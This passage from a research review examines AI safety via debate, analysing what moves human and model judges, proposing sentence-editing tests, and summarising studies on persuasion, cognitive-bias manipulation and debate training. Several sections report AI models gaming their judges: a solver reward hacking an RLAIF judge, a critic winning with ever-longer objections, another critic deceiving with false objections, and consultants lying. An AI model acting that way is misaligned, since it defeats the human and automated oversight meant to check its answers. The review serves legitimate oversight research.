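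Neither team did the same for right verdicts, so a debate won on an incidental quotation would not appear in these figures. There are signs that such wins occur. When GPT-4 was the consultant, Michael and colleagues' judges were right 87% of the time if it defended the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time if it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges often caught it in a clumsy lie. Such a lie is good evidence that the consultant is defending the wrong answer, but it needn't involve the part of the story that determines the right one.

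Quotations seem to decide many verdicts. Of the 16 judges who gave Khan and colleagues feedback, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. But what persuades one judge may persuade another less. Khan and colleagues made debaters more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of an argument and having a model pick the most convincing. Judges were less accurate when a different model did the picking, which Khan and colleagues attribute to the two models' different preferences. Stronger debaters still led to more accurate verdicts with all three judge models tested.

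### Editing a sentence so that the answer changes

Text allows a better test of importance than pixels do, because a small edit can reverse the answer to a question about a passage and still leave the passage reading naturally. With fiction, the result is also easy to interpret, because the text largely determines what is true in the story.

Suppose a story includes four facts, and the question is whether Lena caught the first ferry. She did, because the ferry left half an hour after she arrived.

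| Original sentence | Edited sentence | Did Lena catch the first ferry? |
|---|---|---|
| The first ferry was due to leave at nine. | The first ferry was due to leave at eight. | Yes |
| Lena reached the harbour at half past nine. | Lena reached the harbour at half past ten. | No |
| Fog kept the ferry in port until ten. | The ferry left on time. | No |
| At noon she photographed the island's lighthouse. | At noon she photographed a cat. | Yes |

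The honest debater might win by quoting the sentence about the lighthouse, which suggests that Lena reached the island. The judge may base the decision on that sentence, but editing it doesn't change the true answer. The liar might quote the time she reached the harbour, half an hour after the ferry was due to leave. That sentence is causally important, although the liar uses it to support the wrong answer.

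In a real experiment, one group of readers would answer the question from the whole edited story, without knowing what had changed. Their answers would show whether the quoted sentence affected the true answer. A separate group of judges would see the debate with the edited quotation, which would show whether the sentence affected the verdict. As a baseline, the experimenter would make similar edits to sentences that nobody quoted. Debates that consist only of quotations would be easiest to use, because an argument about the original sentence might make no sense after the edit.

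Too small an edit could make an important sentence look irrelevant. If Lena had arrived at a quarter to ten, for example, she would still have caught the ferry. The experimenter would also have to change every other mention of the same fact, or readers could recover the original answer. Long stories make this harder, and Michael and colleagues chose questions that need more than one or two sentences of context. The shorter passages that Perez and colleagues used would be a better place to start. A RACE passage has about 18 sentences, so an experimenter could edit each one in turn and compare the sentences the agents chose with those that change the answer when edited.

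None of the experiments described here edited a passage in this way. Some newer debates would be less suitable for the test because they concern facts about the world. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the debaters support their cases with reference sources. Rewriting a source could change what a careful reader should believe, but not whether the claim is true.

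## What moved human and model judges in recent studies

Most of the judges who gave Khan and colleagues feedback said they had relied on quotations. But judges can be wrong about which evidence persuaded them. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test what affects verdicts by changing what the judge sees, though most vary the arguments around the evidence rather than the evidence itself.

### Changing how one side argues

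*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment in which 369 people each read one debate between language models about a detective story and chose between two suspects. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent person. The judges never saw the story. The researchers produced 68 debates about four stories, and in 64 of them one side argued in a way designed to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. That side was right in half of these 64 debates. Neither side could invent facts.

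The manipulation moved verdicts towards the side that used it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). None of the four kinds of manipulation had a significant effect by itself. One kind also gave the manipulated side an extra supporting reason, so the difference was not only in style. The researchers kept a manipulated debate only if it won over at least one of six model judges and lost none. This selection probably made the effect larger, though a debater trained to win would also favour whatever persuades judges.

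The evidence that manipulation helps whichever side uses it is weaker than the 8.6-point average suggests. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker's case was the manipulated one, and 49.7% of the time when the opponent's was. The average is half the difference between those rates. But in the debates without any manipulation, 70.8% of 72 judges chose the first speaker, so manipulating the first speaker's case didn't improve on leaving it alone. With so few judges, though, the 70.8% could easily be ten points too high.

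Judges were right 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41% when the accuser spoke second. The researchers attribute this gap to speaking order. However, the accuser always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the first two stories may have been easier to judge.

### The clues that judges cited

Judges could explain their verdicts afterwards, and the researchers sorted 242 explanations by main reason. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. The researchers suggest that directing judges towards such evidence might help, but the results for individual stories make this less convincing.

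| Story | Right, citing physical evidence | Right, giving another main reason |
|---|---|---|
| *The Diamond Necklace* | 29 of 34 (85%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | 12 of 19 (63%) | 31 of 41 (76%) |
| The other two stories | 2 of 3 | 51 of 129 (40%) |

The overall gap exists partly because judges rarely cited physical evidence in the two stories they found hardest. In the two easier stories, the relationship is positive in one and negative in the other.

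In the necklace story, the thief is a guest whose pointed heels leave marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel with large pockets. Many judges argued that he could have hidden the necklace in his pockets. The researchers classified this reason as "opportunity", although a pocket is as physical as a mark on a carpet. Only 2 of the 13 judges in that category were right. In this story, then, "physical evidence" may largely mean the heel marks, which point to the thief. A judge who chose her for another reason would probably still mention them.

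In the quarterback story, a mother has locked up her son and claims that he left his packed lunch at home. The clue is that the lunch is in his school locker, which contradicts her account. All nine judges who gave an inconsistency as their main reason had this story, and all nine were right. The researchers counted them separately from the judges who cited physical evidence. Judges should therefore look for different things in different cases, and a rule that favours physical evidence could mislead them.

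Citing physical evidence didn't protect judges from the manipulation either. In manipulated debates, 31 of the 45 judges who cited it chose the manipulated side (69%), compared with 90 of the other 151 (60%). One judge sided with the manipulated debater, who accused the colonel, because the colonel's pockets offered a better opportunity than the marks in the carpet. The judge's only stated reasons were the pockets and how persuasively that side presented them, so it's unclear whether the judge would have chosen the thief in a plainer debate.

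Judges' stated reasons can't establish what moved them. Suppose 50 of 100 judges choose a side when it argues plainly and 59 choose it when it argues manipulatively, and all 59 cite the same clue. At least nine of those verdicts depended on the manipulation, but nobody can tell which ones from the explanations. To find out how many verdicts depended on the clue, an experimenter would have to remove it from some debates.

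Asking judges whether they noticed biased arguing is not much better. About 55% reported it in the manipulated debates, compared with 49% in the others. The 88 judges who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it less often than the other judges had (48% against 63%). But they answered after giving their verdicts, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. They were also no more accurate than the other judges, which is unsurprising because the manipulated side was right half the time.

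### Plausible explanations of wrong answers

Those judges depended on the debaters for every fact. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested judges that could see the evidence themselves. Each of 14 models saw an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, with a question and a proposed answer, and had to accept or reject the answer. The researchers kept the answer the same and varied only the accompanying explanation. The main test used 96 wrong answers and 84 correct ones.

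| Accompanying text | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberate persuasion | 29.9% | 12.6% |

A plain justification made judges reject wrong answers 12.7 points less often, step-by-step reasoning 13.8 points and deliberate persuasion 12.5 points. The persuasive texts used 41 techniques, and the more rhetorical ones worked no better than the others. A debater may therefore need only a coherent case for its answer, and no special skill, to mislead a judge of this kind.

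The judges also became less likely to reject correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Cai and colleagues separate the two effects with signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well a judge tells right from wrong from how readily it accepts:

d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(correct answers rejected)

c = ½ × [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(correct answers rejected)]

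Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the judges better distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and a lower c means they accept answers more readily. Based on the averages in the table, a plain justification lowers c from −0.46 to −0.84 but raises d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. The explanations made the judges more lenient without clearly making them better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

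The judges' leniency seems to come from support for the specific answer, not from extra text alone. An empty explanation, which has the form of an explanation but contains nothing about the particular image, question or answer, made the judges slightly stricter, raising c by 0.08. Reasoning copied from a different question in the same field made all 14 judges much stricter.

A judge accepted 10% of the wrong answers it had previously called "definitely incorrect" when they came with an empty explanation, and between 36% and 39% when they came with a plausible one. The 10% reflects how often verdicts change by chance or because of the format.

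Judges still used the image. When the researchers replaced it with a blank for 11 of the judges, discrimination got worse in 40 of 44 comparisons. But drawing attention to part of an image could make judges less likely to reject wrong answers. On a separate set of questions about objects in photographs, 12 judges rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with a plain one. The figure fell to 50.3% when the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, which was in the photograph but was not the correct object.

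The eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, rejected wrong answers about 20 points less often when given explanations. For four of the six proprietary models, the drop was 4 to 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without them, although explanations did mislead Luna on the questions about objects.

### Recognising a conflict and ruling one way

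None of these judges heard a case against the proposed answer. An opponent would supply one, but that helps only if the judge lets contrary evidence affect its verdict. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, examined this with 150 factual claims whose evidence human annotators had labelled as conflicting. The judges saw all the evidence the annotators had collected and could classify it as supporting the claim, refuting it, conflicting or insufficient.

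Four recent models ruled one way on between 21.3% and 48.0% of these claims, even though their instructions gave three worked examples and told them not to reduce a conflict to a single direction. With neutral instructions, the range was 59.3% to 64.4%. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three older models ruled the claim false, with an average confidence of 96%.

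Xu then asked the judges in a new conversation whether the evidence was substantially two-sided. The two judges for which this test met its preset conditions said yes for about two thirds of the claims on which they had wrongly ruled one way, and for less than 12% of those where a one-sided verdict had been correct. So these models could usually recognise the conflict when asked about it, even though they had ruled one way. The separate question may have drawn their attention to something they had not considered when ruling. Having the judges break down the evidence themselves before the verdict lowered the error rate for three of the four, but corrected only about half of the wrong one-sided verdicts.

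Someone who saw only the verdict and the evidence for it would assume that the other side had little to support it. However, the models also ruled one way at broadly similar rates when the evidence was insufficient, and on a second, artificial data set, three of the four did so more often with insufficient evidence than with conflicting evidence. The study therefore doesn't show that the models had a particular tendency to pick one side of a conflict. They may simply avoid any answer that withholds a verdict. Xu also cautions that nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels.

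### Three studies in which debate helped

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* compared debate with consultancy on factual claims about COVID-19. The 68 human judges, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones, judged claims before and after 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

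Across the published subgroups combined, judges in consultancy ended up right in 84% of sessions when the consultant defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. Having an opponent seems to have prevented many of these errors. Judges with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. Debate made these judges more accurate than consultancy did, by 15.2 percentage points. The advantage for sceptical judges was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

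The advisers in both arrangements could cite reference sources, so access to sources alone doesn't explain the difference. The opposing case probably does, although two debaters could also present more material than one consultant. The study did not remove or replace any sources, so it can't show which ones the verdicts depended on.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* used less familiar subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The whole project involved 507 human judgments over five experiments. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). The researchers had arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false general belief, which left plenty to correct. Accuracy after debate was still not far above chance.

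Among model judges with no assigned starting belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The contrast in the title depends partly on how much the judges knew beforehand. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by fewer percentage points than people's did, but its error rate fell by more, 37% compared with 28%.

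Another experiment in this study comes closer to testing what people took from the evidence. After reading a debate, judges answered a question about a claim related to the one debated. Someone who had understood the reasons for the right answer should often be able to apply them to the related claim. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, but the reported p-value is 1.0, so the result is not evidence that the benefit carries over, as the researchers say it does.

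Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as the reward for another over many rounds of training. The second model may learn reward hacking, which here means winning approval for wrong answers. The researchers trained a model to solve mathematics problems for a frozen, less capable judge. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, which was rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution.

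Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the right answers. With a critic, the verdicts remained reliable for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when trained on the true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the true answers. The debate version used a quarter of the learning rate and only half of each batch for solving problems, so slower learning may explain some of the delay in reward hacking, though it would less easily explain the higher peak.

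The benefit depended on limiting the length of the critic's objections. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues expect the players to usually hack the judge unless such limits restrict them. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which accuracy rose but the critic learned to deceive the judge with false objections. They attribute the difference partly to the easier problems in that study, which the model could mostly solve before training.

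The judge ruled only on whether the final answer was correct. A critic could therefore win against a wrong answer by objecting to a sound step, and the verdict would still count as accurate.

### Why the results differ

These studies varied different things, so some of their results are compatible even though they seem to point in opposite directions.

| Study | Judges | What the judge saw | Main result |
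|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* | People | Both sides' accounts of a hidden story | Verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the manipulated side |
| Cai and colleagues | Models | The whole image and one side's explanation | Judges rejected 12.5 to 13.8 points fewer wrong answers |
| Xu | Models | All the collected evidence, with no debaters | One-sided verdicts on 21.3% to 48.0% of conflicting cases |
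| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | Both sides' arguments, with cited sources | 10 points more accurate than after consultancy |
| *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* | People and models | Both sides' arguments | People gained 16 points, models gave mixed results |
| Kenton and colleagues | A model | The whole solution and a critique | Less reward hacking and a peak 2 points higher |

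The detective study compared debates with other debates, while the COVID-19 study compared debate with a single adviser. An opponent can protect judges from a one-sided case and still leave them open to manipulation by either side. The detective debates were also unusually hard to judge. The researchers paired the culprit with the innocent suspect whom readers of the story most often thought guilty, and judges were right only about 52% of the time overall. Unlike judges in the COVID-19 study, they couldn't question the debaters, though questions made no difference in Khan and colleagues' debates.

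Seeing all the evidence doesn't help much unless the judge can interpret it. When the multimodal judges had to answer the main questions themselves, they were right only 52% of the time on average. On a set of easy questions, which they answered correctly 93% of the time, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%. The drop on the main set was larger, at 12.5 points, so explanations seem to have more influence when the judge can't work out the answer alone. The same may apply to people judging unfamiliar science. It could also explain why a critic helped in mathematics, where a short objection can direct a weak judge to a step it can check.

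The debaters also had different incentives. In the COVID-19 and science studies, the researchers only told models to argue for a side, so the models could not learn what worked on their judges. The critic in the mathematics study could, and it learned to win by arguing at length until the researchers limited its objections. Its judge was not trained, so it could not learn to discount the tactic as the trained judges in the 2026 pixel study could. The gains with untrained debaters may therefore shrink once debaters can practise against the same judge.
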